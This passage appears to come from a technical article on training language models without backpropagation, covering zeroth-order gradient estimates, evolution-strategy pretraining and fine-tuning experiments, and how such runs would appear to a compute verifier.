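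Testing in opposite pairs halves the rebuilding, because the two members of a pair share one perturbation, and moves the crossing to 200 copies. With a mixture of experts, the crossing comes at fewer copies. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, but an update to the whole model has to cover all 671 billion, about 18 times as many. At 100 tokens per member, its crossing would come at five or six copies, or about 11 with pairs.

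Salimans and colleagues found that rebuilding took a small fraction of the time, even with 1,440 workers. Their networks were small, and each evaluation lasted for a whole game or walk, which corresponds to a large T. Reinforcement learning on long answers has the same advantage. At 5,000 tokens per member, a dense model would reach the crossing only at 5,000 copies. In pretraining, a developer could also give each member more text, but the forward passes would then take proportionally more compute. For larger networks, Salimans and colleagues also suggest having each worker perturb only some of the parameters.

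The copies could also divide the rebuilding among themselves and exchange the results, but each result is as long as the list of parameters, so this would bring back the heavy traffic that shared seeds avoid. *Accelerating LLM Pretraining with Zeroth-Order Curvature on Idle Serving Compute* (Ma, Cai and colleagues, 2026) accepts this traffic in a hybrid design, where machines that run only forward passes assist an ordinary training run. The assisting machines add up their perturbations locally and return a list the size of a gradient. For a verifier, this means that a run with many copies and short texts cannot have both small messages and updates that take little compute.

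### The estimate gets worse as the model grows

The larger problem is the quality of the updates. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Scaling Zero-Order Pretraining Through Model Sharding*, give a short proof of how the error depends on the number of parameters when the entries of z are 1 or −1. The error in the first entry of the estimate consists of the cross terms z₁z₂g₂, z₁z₃g₃ and so on. Its square averages to g₂² + g₃² + … + g_d², which is every squared entry of the gradient except the first. Adding up the errors over all d entries counts each squared entry d − 1 times. Averaging over n independent directions divides the total by n, so

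expected squared error / squared length of the gradient = (d − 1)/n

In the three-parameter example, the squared errors of the four estimates are 22, 10, 10 and 6, which average 12. The squared length of the true gradient is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the ratio is 2, which matches d − 1.

The law also holds in a real network. Chaubard and colleagues compared estimates with the exact gradient in a language model of about 8 million parameters. Raising the number of directions from 64 to 1,024 cut the error by 94%, almost exactly the 93.75% that the formula gives. Using 16 times as much text per update cut it by only 47%, because more text doesn't reduce the randomness of the directions.

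For a model with 350 million parameters and 1,048,576 directions, the expected squared error is about 334 times the squared length of the gradient, so the noise in the update is about 18 times as long as the gradient. For a model with 671 billion parameters, it would be 800 times as long.

In a large model, a single random direction is almost exactly perpendicular to the gradient. The cosine of the angle between them would be 1 if they matched and 0 if they were perpendicular. In d dimensions its expected size, ignoring the sign, is about √(2/(πd)), which is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ at 350 million parameters. Ma and colleagues measured this cosine while pretraining a model of that size and while fine-tuning about 790,000 added parameters, where the formula gives 9 × 10⁻⁴. Both measurements matched the formula.

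Refining the estimator does not remove this problem. Forward-mode differentiation computes the slope along z exactly, without needing ε, but the error comes from the choice of direction, not from measuring the slope. EGGROLL's perturbations are more efficient to apply, but for large matrices they have nearly the same expected squared error as fully random ones. Sarkar and colleagues prove that in large models, with perturbations small enough to keep training stable, the average update of an evolution strategy converges to the ordinary gradient, so a population gives a noisy estimate of that gradient rather than a wider search.

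A developer can compensate for noisy updates by taking smaller steps. Malladi and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, the largest safe step is n/(d + n − 1) times that of ordinary gradient descent, where n is the number of directions per update and d is the number of parameters. In that case, using one direction per update makes the steps d times smaller, so training needs roughly d times as many. Using more directions allows larger steps, but each update then needs more forward passes.

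### Why the cost can grow with the square of model size

Chaubard and colleagues conclude that the computation needed for an equally accurate update grows as d², because the number of directions needed to keep the relative error fixed and the computation per forward pass both grow in proportion to d. Making a model ten times larger therefore increases the computation per update a hundredfold, whereas the computation for backpropagation on the same amount of text increases tenfold.

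One way to reduce the error in zeroth-order gradient estimates is to split the model into blocks that learn separately. If each of N equal blocks has its own loss, perturbing one block adds no noise to the estimates for the others, and the relative error falls by a factor of about N. With four blocks, Chaubard and colleagues measured a factor of 4.02. Their blocks are small language models that each train on a different part of the data and exchange nothing during training. But the blocks cannot learn shared internal representations, which are much of the reason for training one large model.

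The d² argument assumes that updates must be equally accurate, but a developer may not need that accuracy. Ordinary gradients are noisy too, because they are computed from a sample of the data. The important measure is how much computation a method needs to reach a given loss, which mathematicians have studied directly.

*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2013) analysed convex problems, in which the loss is shaped like a bowl. On a problem with d parameters, the error remaining after k steps shrinks as 1/√k for a gradient method and as √d/√k for a two-point method, so the two-point method needs about d times as many steps to reach the same accuracy. The paper also proved that, on the hardest convex problems, no method that uses only pairs of loss values can improve on that rate by more than a constant or, in some cases, a logarithmic factor.

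A theorem about the hardest problems doesn't establish how hard language models are to train. Their losses are not convex, and they may have structure that makes random directions much less wasteful. Without such structure, MeZO could hardly have worked. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the expected cosine between a random direction and the gradient is about 7 × 10⁻⁶, even lower than in Ma and colleagues' pretraining run. Malladi and colleagues still fine-tuned all the parameters of such a model with one direction per step, so a tiny cosine does not by itself show that training will fail.

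### When is a large model effectively small?

The usual explanation is that the loss has a low effective dimension. Salimans and colleagues illustrate the idea with a linear model whose inputs are duplicated. This doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder, because each parameter has the same effect as its duplicate. The difficulty depends on how many independent things the training has to get right.

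Malladi and colleagues make this precise by looking at the curvature of the loss. The noise in an update pushes the parameters in random directions. In a direction where the loss is flat, that push does no harm. In a direction where the loss curves steeply, it raises the loss, and the optimizer has to take smaller steps to compensate. The total harm depends on the sum of the curvatures over all directions, whereas ordinary gradient descent has to worry only about the steepest. The ratio of the two is the effective rank:

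r = sum of all curvatures / largest curvature

If the loss curves equally in every direction, the effective rank r equals d and the worst case applies. If it curves in only a few, r is small, and Malladi and colleagues prove that the slowdown depends on r/n instead of d/n. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and its loss has a curvature of 1 in each of 100 directions and is flat in the rest. Its effective rank is 100. Even slight curvature in the remaining directions can raise that number substantially. If each had a curvature of 0.001, together they would add almost 1,000, bringing the effective rank to about 1,100.

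Measuring r in a large language model would have taken too much computation, so the evidence is indirect. Earlier studies of smaller networks had found that most curvatures are close to zero. Others had shown that some language models can learn a new task by changing fewer than 200 adjustable numbers. In Malladi and colleagues' experiments, MeZO did not learn much faster when it trained far fewer parameters, which is what one would expect if the number of parameters were not the limit.

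These results apply to models that have already learned a lot. The proof assumes that the model has trained for many steps on an objective close to the new one. Malladi and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing to pretraining and to prompts, which phrase each task as the kind of text prediction the model already does. In their preliminary experiments, MeZO worked only with prompts. Rewording a task doesn't change the number of parameters, so this result supports the view that the shape of the loss matters more than how many there are. It also shows that a change in wording can be enough to lose the favourable shape.

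Liu, Lang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that researchers have given up on zeroth-order training too early. They accept that the error grows with the number of parameters, d, when the perturbations cover the whole parameter space. They propose restricting the perturbations to a subspace, made up of a smaller set of r directions and their combinations, so that the error grows with r instead. But the estimate can recover only the part of the gradient that lies inside the subspace, and a random subspace contains on average r/d of the gradient's squared length. For a thousand random directions in a model with a billion parameters, that is a millionth. The method is therefore useful only if the developer can find a subspace that contains much more of the gradient than a random one would.

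Fine-tuning helps somewhat with that, because the pretrained model already contains the features a new task needs, while a network with random parameters does not. Malladi and colleagues assume long prior training in their theorem, so it gives no reason to expect a small effective rank at the start of pretraining, though it does not rule one out. The most direct evidence comes from attempts to pretrain models with forward passes alone.

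## Can these methods pretrain a language model from scratch?

Zeroth-order methods can pretrain small language models, but they did far worse than backpropagation in the two studies with a strong backpropagation baseline. The studies in which they matched or beat backpropagation used a weak baseline or very little text.

The studies report loss in different units. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the token that came next. If that probability was 1/8, the loss is 3 bits (base-2 logarithm) or 2.08 nats (natural logarithm), so one nat is about 1.44 bits. Most of the models below read text one byte at a time, roughly one character, so bits per byte is the most convenient common unit. A model that gave all 256 possible bytes equal probability would score 8. A score of 3.4 leaves as much uncertainty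 as a choice among about 11 equally likely bytes, and a score of 1.5 as much as a choice among about three.

### A million versions of an integer network

Sarkar and colleagues used EGGROLL to pretrain a recurrent network that they had designed without regard for gradients. The network reads text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size. It has six layers of width 256, and all its weights are 8-bit integers. It has no separate nonlinear functions, because clipping numbers to the 8-bit range provides the nonlinearity.

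The training text was MiniPile, a small and varied collection. Each update used 16 sequences, and the population ranged from 2 to 1,048,576. Larger populations learned more from the same text, and a population of 2, roughly what MeZO uses, did much worse than the large ones. The largest reached 3.40 bits per byte, while a transformer (the architecture behind nearly all large language models) with the same depth and width reached 3.58 with backpropagation.

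The transformer is a weak baseline because it was trained with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies the same step size to every parameter. Language-model developers almost always use Adam or a similar optimizer because transformers learn much better with it. The two networks also differed in architecture and number format, so the gap of 0.18 can't be attributed to the training method. The runs used equal amounts of text, but the largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the transformer.

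The difference was probably much larger in operations than in GPU-hours. Each member of the population read 100 characters per update, so the largest population processed about 105 million characters to learn from 16 short sequences. If the transformer's sequences were equally long, its forward and backward passes took as much compute as forward passes over 4,800 characters, about 22,000 times less. A batch that small leaves most of a GPU idle, so counting GPU-hours overstates how much compute backpropagation needs.

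Sarkar and colleagues present the extra computation as a way to get more out of limited data, which could matter to a developer with enough chips but too little text. They credit Andreas Kirsch with finding that the loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of operations. If so, each equal reduction in loss requires multiplying the computation by the same factor.

### A billion parameters and ten characters of context

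Chaubard and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Scaling Recurrent Neural Networks to a Billion Parameters with Zero-Order Optimization*, trained much larger networks. These were LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, with 100,000 to 1.1 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on sequences of only ten characters from Penn Treebank, a small collection of text.

With 512 directions per update, networks of up to 100 million parameters scored between 3.4 and 3.6 bits per character, compared with 3.5 to 4.1 for the same kind of network trained with backpropagation. These similar scores are weak evidence of parity, because ten characters are about two words, which leaves little to learn beyond spelling. Size also didn't help in these results, since the network with 100 million parameters scored slightly worse (3.56) than the one with 100,000 (3.42). Backpropagation got its worst score with its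 largest network, which had started to memorise the training text.

The 1.1-billion-parameter network learned faster and reached a lower loss than the smaller ones in the plotted runs. But Chaubard and Kochenderfer say that Penn Treebank is too small to show how well large networks generalise. They also trained a 4.3-billion-parameter network, but only to memorise a single sequence of 100 random symbols.

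On that memorisation task, the zeroth-order method needed up to 19 times fewer updates than backpropagation to train a network of 300,000 parameters. But each update took 1,024 forward passes, while a backpropagation update takes about as much computation as three, so the method used about 18 times as much computation overall. At 270 million parameters, the largest size that backpropagation could fit on the same GPU, the method needed half as many updates as backpropagation and used about 170 times as much computation.

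### Splitting the model into experts

Chaubard and colleagues ran the most careful comparison, using about 80,000 GPU-hours to test the split into separately trained blocks described earlier. They call the design SOMA (Sharded Optimization Mixture of Assemblies). They sorted 100 billion bytes of educational web pages from the FineWeb-Edu collection into topics and trained a separate LSTM, called an expert, on each topic alone. To predict new text, SOMA uses a fixed rule to pick up to four experts whose topics match the opening of the text, then averages their predictions.

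Separate losses make the updates less noisy. Suppose two experts share one loss, and in one test the change to expert A raises it by 3 while the change to expert B lowers it by 1. The loss rises by 2 overall, so the update moves both experts away from the changes tested, even though B's was an improvement. With separate losses, the update would move B toward its change.

To check that separate losses improve learning, not just the estimates, Chaubard and colleagues trained the same four experts from the same starting point using either separate losses or their sum. After 1,000 updates, separate losses led by 0.05 bits per byte in all three repetitions. Late in training, with much smaller steps, the lead was less than 0.001.

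In the main comparison, each method trained a model of about 8.4 million parameters using about 150 GPU-hours. A model with two experts reached 2.54 bits per byte. A single LSTM reached 2.89 with 64 directions per update, 3.04 with 256 and 2.89 with 1,024, so using the compute for more accurate updates didn't help. A reproduction of EGGROLL reached 3.19, though it used a different type of recurrent network.

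Less noise explains only part of the experts' lead. Smaller networks also ran more efficiently, so each expert completed 65,000 updates in the time that the single model with 64 directions completed 30,000. After 30,000 updates each, the experts scored 2.70, so nearly half of their lead came from the extra updates.

The same models kept their lead on Wikipedia articles, but all the scores rose by about 0.4, which is more than the gap between two experts and one model on the original text. Comparing the 2.54 here with the 3.40 that Sarkar and colleagues reported on MiniPile would therefore give little evidence about which method is better.

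These runs were not purely zeroth-order either, because the output layer, which turns the network's last set of numbers into probabilities, learned from an exact gradient. Computing that gradient requires only the results of the forward pass and the right answer, without a backward pass through the network. But it meant that the roughly 8,000 parameters in each output layer were trained without the noise that affected all the others.

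### The backpropagation controls

Chaubard and colleagues also trained models of the same sizes with backpropagation. After 50 GPU-hours, a single model reached 1.47 bits per byte on validation text with backpropagation and 3.06 with the zeroth-order method. For two experts, the scores were 1.55 and 2.79, respectively. The researchers state that their recipes show no training advantage over backpropagation on this task.

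Much more computation did not close the gap. The longest zeroth-order run trained 256 tiny experts for a total of 41,900 GPU-hours and reached 2.47 on the same validation text. Backpropagation was a full bit better after 50 GPU-hours, less than 1/800 of that time. The hardware and settings differed between these runs, and splitting a model into 256 parts has drawbacks, but neither seems likely to explain most of the gap.

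Extra parameters also helped little. A system of eight experts with 272,000 parameters in total reached 2.44 in 1,070 GPU-hours, using 1,024 directions per update. The 256-expert system had 31 times as many parameters and used 39 times as much GPU time, with 64 directions per update, but did slightly worse. Larger models usually do better when pretrained with backpropagation. If that isn't true of zeroth-order pretraining, developers have much less reason to attempt it at scale.

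The experts exchange no data while they train, so a limit on interconnect traffic wouldn't stop them as long as each is small enough to train inside one group of chips. The same is true of experts trained by backpropagation. Eight of those, each trained on its own GPU, reached 1.70 bits per byte after 100 GPU-hours, well below any zeroth-order score in the study (lower is better).

### Do transformers fare any better?

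The networks described so far were all recurrent, partly because a recurrent network needs little memory for each version being tested. Researchers have made fewer attempts to pretrain transformers this way.

Allaire, Ghazvini Nejad and colleagues (2025) described *Zeroth order optimization for pretraining language models* as the first study of the subject. They used a model of 20 million parameters and concluded that the main obstacle was the number of dimensions, the same problem that the variance law describes.

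A follow-up from the same group, *Zeroth-order Kronecker optimization for pretraining language models* (2025), moved to GPT-2 Small, a transformer with about 125 million parameters. It found that the information in individual layers' gradients was spread across many directions during pretraining. This weakens the case for Liu and colleagues' proposal to restrict perturbations to a small subspace, which would miss much of the gradient.

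The follow-up's own method, KronZO, builds each perturbation from two small random matrices by multiplying the whole of one by every entry of the other (a Kronecker product). Two 32 by 32 matrices contain 2,048 random numbers and produce a 1,024 by 1,024 perturbation. A rank-one perturbation of that size also requires storing 2,048 random numbers, but it is less varied because all its rows are multiples of one another. Each KronZO test still returns only one number about the loss, so the noise should still grow with the number of parameters.

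The clearest failure comes from Ma and colleagues, who used a two-point method like MeZO to pretrain GPT-2-style transformers on OpenWebText, another collection of web pages. At 355 million parameters, the loss stalled near 8.5 nats per token, while AdamW, a widely used variant of Adam, brought it below 3.0 in the same number of steps. At 770 million parameters, the loss after 20,000 steps was 8.01 with the two-point method and 2.84 with AdamW.

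The 770-million-parameter model learned very little. Its loss of 8.01 nats per token means it was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3,000 equally likely tokens, compared with 17 for AdamW. A GPT-2 token covers roughly four bytes of English, so this loss converts to about 2.9 bits per byte, which is numerically no worse than the single LSTMs above. But a model that uses tokens starts from a better score, because the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, has already grouped letters into common words and word pieces before training begins. Random guessing among the 50,257 tokens would score 10.8 nats per token, or about 3.9 bits per byte, whereas random guessing at single bytes would score 8 bits per byte.

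The experiment was a harsh test of zeroth-order training. MeZO normally tries one direction per step, so this run doesn't show how well a population of a million would do. Such a step also uses less compute than an AdamW step, two forward passes instead of the equivalent of three. But more steps probably wouldn't have made it work, because the 355-million-parameter run made almost no progress after the first few thousand steps.

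### Forward-only machines as assistants

Ma and colleagues put noisy estimates to better use in their hybrid design, ZO-Curv. The training machines still use backpropagation to find which way to move each parameter. Other machines, which run only forward passes, estimate the curvature of the loss. These estimates help the optimizer set the size of its steps, which are short where the loss curves sharply and long where it is nearly flat.

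Step sizes can tolerate much more noise than directions. If a curvature estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the parameter moves too far or too little, but still in the right direction. A noisy gradient estimate often has the wrong sign, which moves the parameter in the wrong direction. ZO-Curv also averages its curvature estimates over many steps and caps the size of each step, which limits the effect of a bad estimate.

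The exchange between the two groups works as follows:

1. The training machines send a complete copy of the current weights, along with a list of the random directions to test.
2. The serving machines choose their own text and sample the "right answers" from the model's own predictions, which is a standard way to estimate this kind of curvature.
3. They test 512 directions with two forward passes each, multiply each direction by the slope they measured, and average the results.
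4. They send back that average, which has one number for every parameter.
5. The training machines square the numbers to estimate curvature and use the result in their next update.

A 770-million-parameter model trained this way reached AdamW's final loss in 3.98 hours instead of 7.53, and in 10,500 steps instead of 20,000. The speed-up was similar for models from 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. These times include only the training machines' work, on the assumption that the serving machines would otherwise have been idle. But Ma and colleagues emulated the serving machines on the same eight GPUs that did the training, and left the time for the extra forward passes out of the total.

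They also ran the two jobs at the same time, with four GPUs for training and four for forward passes. ZO-Curv again reached AdamW's final loss in less than half the time AdamW took. But AdamW used only the four training GPUs, and it might have run nearly twice as fast on all eight. SophiaG, an existing optimizer that computes the same curvature with backpropagation, learned about as much per step, so ZO-Curv's advantage is that it can do part of the work on machines that cannot train.

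Those machines don't need much memory. Running the 1.5-billion-parameter model forward took 8.5 GB, which fits easily on a 24 GB serving card, whereas training it took about eight times as much. A check for backward passes on the serving machines would find none, even though the machines were contributing to a training run.

The traffic would be much easier to detect. At two bytes per number, the weights of the 770-million-parameter model take up about 1.5 GB, and the reply is the same size. A step took about 1.4 seconds, so traffic in each direction would average about 1.1 GB per second, over a thousand times the proposed cap of 1 MB per second. The training machines would also show all the usual signs of backpropagation.

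### How far is this from the frontier?

The table compares the purely forward-only runs with their backpropagation baselines, in bits per byte. Scores can be compared within a row but not between studies, because the text and tokens differ. The two rows for Chaubard and colleagues give validation scores after about 100 GPU-hours for both methods.

| Study | Model trained without backpropagation | Text | Its score | Backpropagation's score |
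|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarkar and colleagues | Six-layer recurrent network with 8-bit weights | MiniPile | 3.40 | 3.58 (transformer, plain SGD) |
| Chaubard and Kochenderfer | LSTM, 100 million parameters | Penn Treebank | 3.56 | 3.46 (LSTM, 1 million parameters) |
| Chaubard and colleagues | One LSTM, 8.3 million parameters | FineWeb-Edu | 2.93 | 1.46 |
| Chaubard and colleagues | Two LSTM experts, 8.4 million parameters | FineWeb-Edu | 2.63 | 1.52 |
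| Ma and colleagues | Transformer, 770 million parameters | OpenWebText | about 2.9 | about 1.0 |

The largest language model here is the 1.1-billion-parameter LSTM, but it is weak evidence because it used only ten characters of context and a tiny dataset. The 770-million-parameter transformer hardly learned. The strongest evidence of real learning comes from the two-expert system with 8.4 million parameters, which trained on 1,024-byte sequences from a large collection and kept its lead on text from a different source. It still scored more than a bit worse than backpropagation.

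DeepSeek-V3 has about 80,000 times as many parameters as the two-expert system, or about 4,400 times as many counting only those it uses for each token. The difference in computation is larger. Each of the two experts did 65,000 updates, with 128 forward passes over 64 sequences per update. That comes to about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations in total, and DeepSeek-V3's training took more than 300,000 times as many. KronZO's GPT-2 Small is closer in size, but DeepSeek-V3 still has more than 5,000 times as many parameters.

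Liu and colleagues, who advocate the approach, acknowledge that work on training from scratch has mostly used small architectures such as image-recognition networks. Only four of the ten recent conference papers they reviewed trained a model from scratch. Larger experiments could still produce surprises, since none of the studies here combined a population in the millions with a large transformer, and 80,000 hours on consumer graphics cards is a small budget for a company that trains frontier models.

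## Do they work for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning?

Methods without a backward pass are far better at improving a working language model than at training one from random parameters. On models with up to 8 billion parameters, evolution strategies have performed nearly as well as the standard reinforcement learning methods, and sometimes better. They used populations of about 30, whereas the best pretraining result with EGGROLL used a population of about a million.

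In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers to problems, a program gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it to teach models to reason, mostly on mathematics and programming problems, because a program can check the results.

### Learning from a score

The usual baseline is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares several of the model's answers to the same problem. Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which two are right and earn a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets a standardised score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Backpropagation then raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it in the wrong ones. PPO, an older method, usually trains a second network to predict the reward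 and compares each answer's reward with that prediction.

Evolution strategies standardise rewards in the same way, but they compare perturbed copies of the model. Each copy answers the same batch of problems, and the parameters move towards the perturbations that did better than average. The method needs only one number per copy and no information about individual tokens.

MeZO tests two opposite weight changes and subtracts the results. This works well when both tests use the same fixed text, but in reinforcement learning a tiny weight change can alter an early word and, with it, the rest of the answer. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this effect on a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*. On a task with fixed text, the losses of copies with opposite changes had a correlation of 0.92, and subtracting them removed 84% of the variance.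 When the model wrote new answers to maths problems, the correlation was at most 0.13 at the same perturbation size, and subtraction roughly doubled the variance, so they test each direction only once.

### Why is a pretrained model easier to improve?

Part of the reason is that a pretrained model can already solve some of the problems. A network with random parameters solves none, so its altered copies all score zero and the scores don't show which changes help. Ties also slow the training of weak models. Two copies that each have an independent 50% chance of solving a problem tie half the time, but if the chance is 1%, they tie 98% of the time.

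Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, give a formula for how often this happens, based on the model's accuracy, the number of problems per test and how strongly the copies' results are correlated. They use it to explain why training with right-or-wrong rewards often needs about 30 directions per update, while training on the ordinary language-model loss can work with one, because two copies almost never have exactly the same loss.

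Ties don't explain how 30 directions can train billions of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the variance law implies that the noise in an update from 30 directions is about 15,000 times as long as the gradient. Training could still work only if nearly all the noise fell in directions that barely change the model's behaviour, which is what a low effective rank means. Malladi and colleagues had only indirect evidence that pretrained models have this property.

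Ba and colleagues trained two models with evolution strategies on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, then reset the parameters that had changed least to their original values. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model kept 89% of its improvement with 79% of the changed parameters reset, and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model kept 97% with 78% reset. With about 92% reset, the Qwen model kept 59% of its improvement and the Llama model kept 19%.

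Most of the individual changes were therefore unnecessary, but they were also the smaller ones. In the Qwen model, the 79% accounted for only about 30% of the squared length of the total change, so the test leaves most of the noise in place. A third model in the same experiment, with 7 billion parameters, got slightly worse at GSM8K during training, so its results don't help explain where the gains came from.

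Ba and colleagues found that population size mattered less for larger Qwen models, whereas larger models would need larger populations if the number of parameters were the limit. After 300 updates, the gap in average reward between populations of 16 and 64 was 0.035 for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 0.005 for the one with 1.5 billion and 0.003 for the one with 3 billion. They connect this result with Gan and Isola's argument that weights which do better on particular tasks are common near a pretrained model's weights.

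The largest model's result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the model scored about 0.9 from early on and gained less than 0.01 between updates 100 and 300 at every population size. The smallest model had more room to improve, but its reward fell with a population of 8. Still, none of the results suggests that the population has to grow in proportion to the model's size, as it would in the worst case.

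### Thirty copies of a billion-parameter model

In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) were the first to fine-tune all the parameters of multi-billion-parameter models with evolution strategies. Earlier work had used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million parameters. Qiu, Gan and colleagues used a population of 30 and left out common refinements such as opposite pairs of perturbations and the Adam optimizer.

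The main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model has to reach a target using given numbers and arithmetic. For example, it can make 24 from 3, 5 and 9 as 9 + 3 × 5. The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. The GRPO column shows the best of three set-ups for each model, and Dr. GRPO is a modified version of GRPO.

| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | Evolution strategies |
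|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.0 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7 | 14.2 | 27.8 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 13.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2 | 35.3 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 50.2 | 61.2 |

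Evolution strategies beat the best alternative on all seven models, by 1 to 17 points. Qiu and colleagues gave the baselines one advantage by tuning each of them separately for each model, while using the same settings for every evolution run. But on the two smallest Qwen models, the choice of GRPO software made more difference than the choice between GRPO and evolution strategies. On the model with 0.5 billion parameters, one version of GRPO solved at most 0.5% of the puzzles and another solved 13%.

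On competition mathematics, the method was competitive with other teams' published models, which were trained with PPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO. It also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-AGI, a set of visual logic puzzles, from 0.2% to 29.5%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's score on Sudoku from 2.5% to 69.5%. Neither of these two tests had a reinforcement learning baseline.

A developer could have good reasons to choose evolution strategies other than evading a verifier. When Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model for short answers, the model trained with GRPO sometimes produced a few meaningless symbols unless they added a penalty for straying from the original model. Models trained with evolution strategies didn't do this, even without the penalty, and their results varied much less from run to run.

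### Sixteen times as many answers per GPU

Training without a backward pass also frees memory, which a GPU can use to generate more answers at once. Sarkar and colleagues compared EGGROLL with GRPO on Countdown, using a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model. RWKV-7 is recurrent, so it doesn't need a cache that grows with the text. On one GPU, EGGROLL generated 1,024 answers in parallel, while GRPO generated 64. In the same time, EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy after 618 updates, and GRPO reached 23% after 915 updates.

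If each update used one full batch, EGGROLL learned from about 630,000 answers and GRPO from about 59,000. EGGROLL needed nearly eleven times as many answers, so its advantage came from producing them faster. A transformer's cache would take up some of the freed memory, and when Sarkar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen transformers, EGGROLL performed about as well as GRPO.

They found a similar advantage on GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-7 model and eight GPUs. EGGROLL generated 8,192 answers in parallel, while GRPO generated 256. They trained their largest model, which had 14 billion parameters, for 12 hours on 32 GPUs. Its accuracy rose from 13% to 30% on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 7% to 33% on the 2025 problems. They say GRPO was infeasible here because of the memory Adam needs. But at 16 bytes per parameter, the weights, gradients and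 optimizer state would take up 224 GB, which a developer could spread over 32 GPUs, so the obstacle was probably their particular set-up.

EGGROLL can also train models whose weights are 8-bit integers, a format developers use to make serving cheaper. Backpropagation is hard to use with integer weights because it relies on very small changes. Sarkar and colleagues converted a 7-billion-parameter model to this format, which left it unable to solve any GSM8K problems. They then recovered part of its ability by training it to imitate the original model. Fine-tuning of this kind could therefore run on hardware and in number formats meant only for inference.

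### A 30-billion-parameter model in 60 GB

Zeroth-order optimizers have also improved at ordinary fine-tuning, where the model learns from examples with known answers. In *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026) modified the two-point method to test many directions per update, make far fewer updates, and reduce the influence of directions in which the loss curves sharply.

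Measuring the curvature takes only one extra evaluation per update, with the unaltered model. If L₊ and L₋ are the losses of the two altered copies and L₀ is that of the original, the curvature along a direction is

c = (L₊ − 2L₀ + L₋) / ε²

The optimizer divides that direction's contribution by |c|^0.1, or leaves it unchanged if |c| is below 1. The small exponent keeps the correction mild, so even a curvature of 100 million, about the highest observed, reduces the contribution by a factor of only 6.3.

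The method, 1.5-SPSA, needs about 60 GB of memory to train OPT-30B, an older Meta model with 30 billion parameters, while backpropagation with Adam would need about 600 GB. The table compares accuracy, in per cent, on the 13-billion-parameter version.

| Task | MeZO | 1.5-SPSA | Backpropagation with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 91.4 | 94.5 | 92.0 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 66.1 | 77.7 | 70.8 |
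| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 67.6 | 76.5 | 77.1 |
| WSC (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 63.5 | 71.2 | 63.5 |
| WiC (does a word have the same meaning twice?) | 61.1 | 61.9 | 70.1 |

On SST-2, the method made 70 updates, compared with 100,000 for MeZO. Total forward passes fell by only about a tenth, from 200,000 to 179,000, but the 2,560 passes in each update can run at the same time on different machines. That makes training much faster for a developer with many GPUs, and it suits the kind of cluster that serves models.

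Chaubard and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't tune backpropagation as thoroughly for large batches and few updates, so the wins over backpropagation are provisional. The tasks are also classification tasks, which are much less demanding than writing a long solution. The OPT-30B results, such as 94.5% on SST-2 and 77.0% on RTE, have no backpropagation baseline.

### Does it damage what the model already knew?

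Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used Qiu and colleagues' software to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 200 Countdown puzzles. They periodically tested it on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its best level. The HellaSwag accuracy of a model trained with GRPO held steady.

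The weights had also moved about a thousand times as far from their original values as under GRPO. GRPO left about 95% of the parameters almost unchanged, while the evolution strategy changed most parameters. Abdi and colleagues suggest that these large, widespread changes caused the forgetting. Qiu and colleagues' poster for ICML 2026, a major machine learning conference, lists overcoming forgetting among the next steps.

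Ba and colleagues dispute the explanation. Their models moved 41 to 44 times as far as under GRPO, yet mostly kept their abilities. They trained three models on GSM8K, then tested them on five other tasks, including science questions and programming. They measured Pass@1, the chance that a single answer is right, and Pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 answers is right. The table gives the average change across the five tasks, in percentage points.

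| Model | Evolution strategies, Pass@1 | GRPO, Pass@1 | Evolution strategies, Pass@32 | GRPO, Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | +1.4 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

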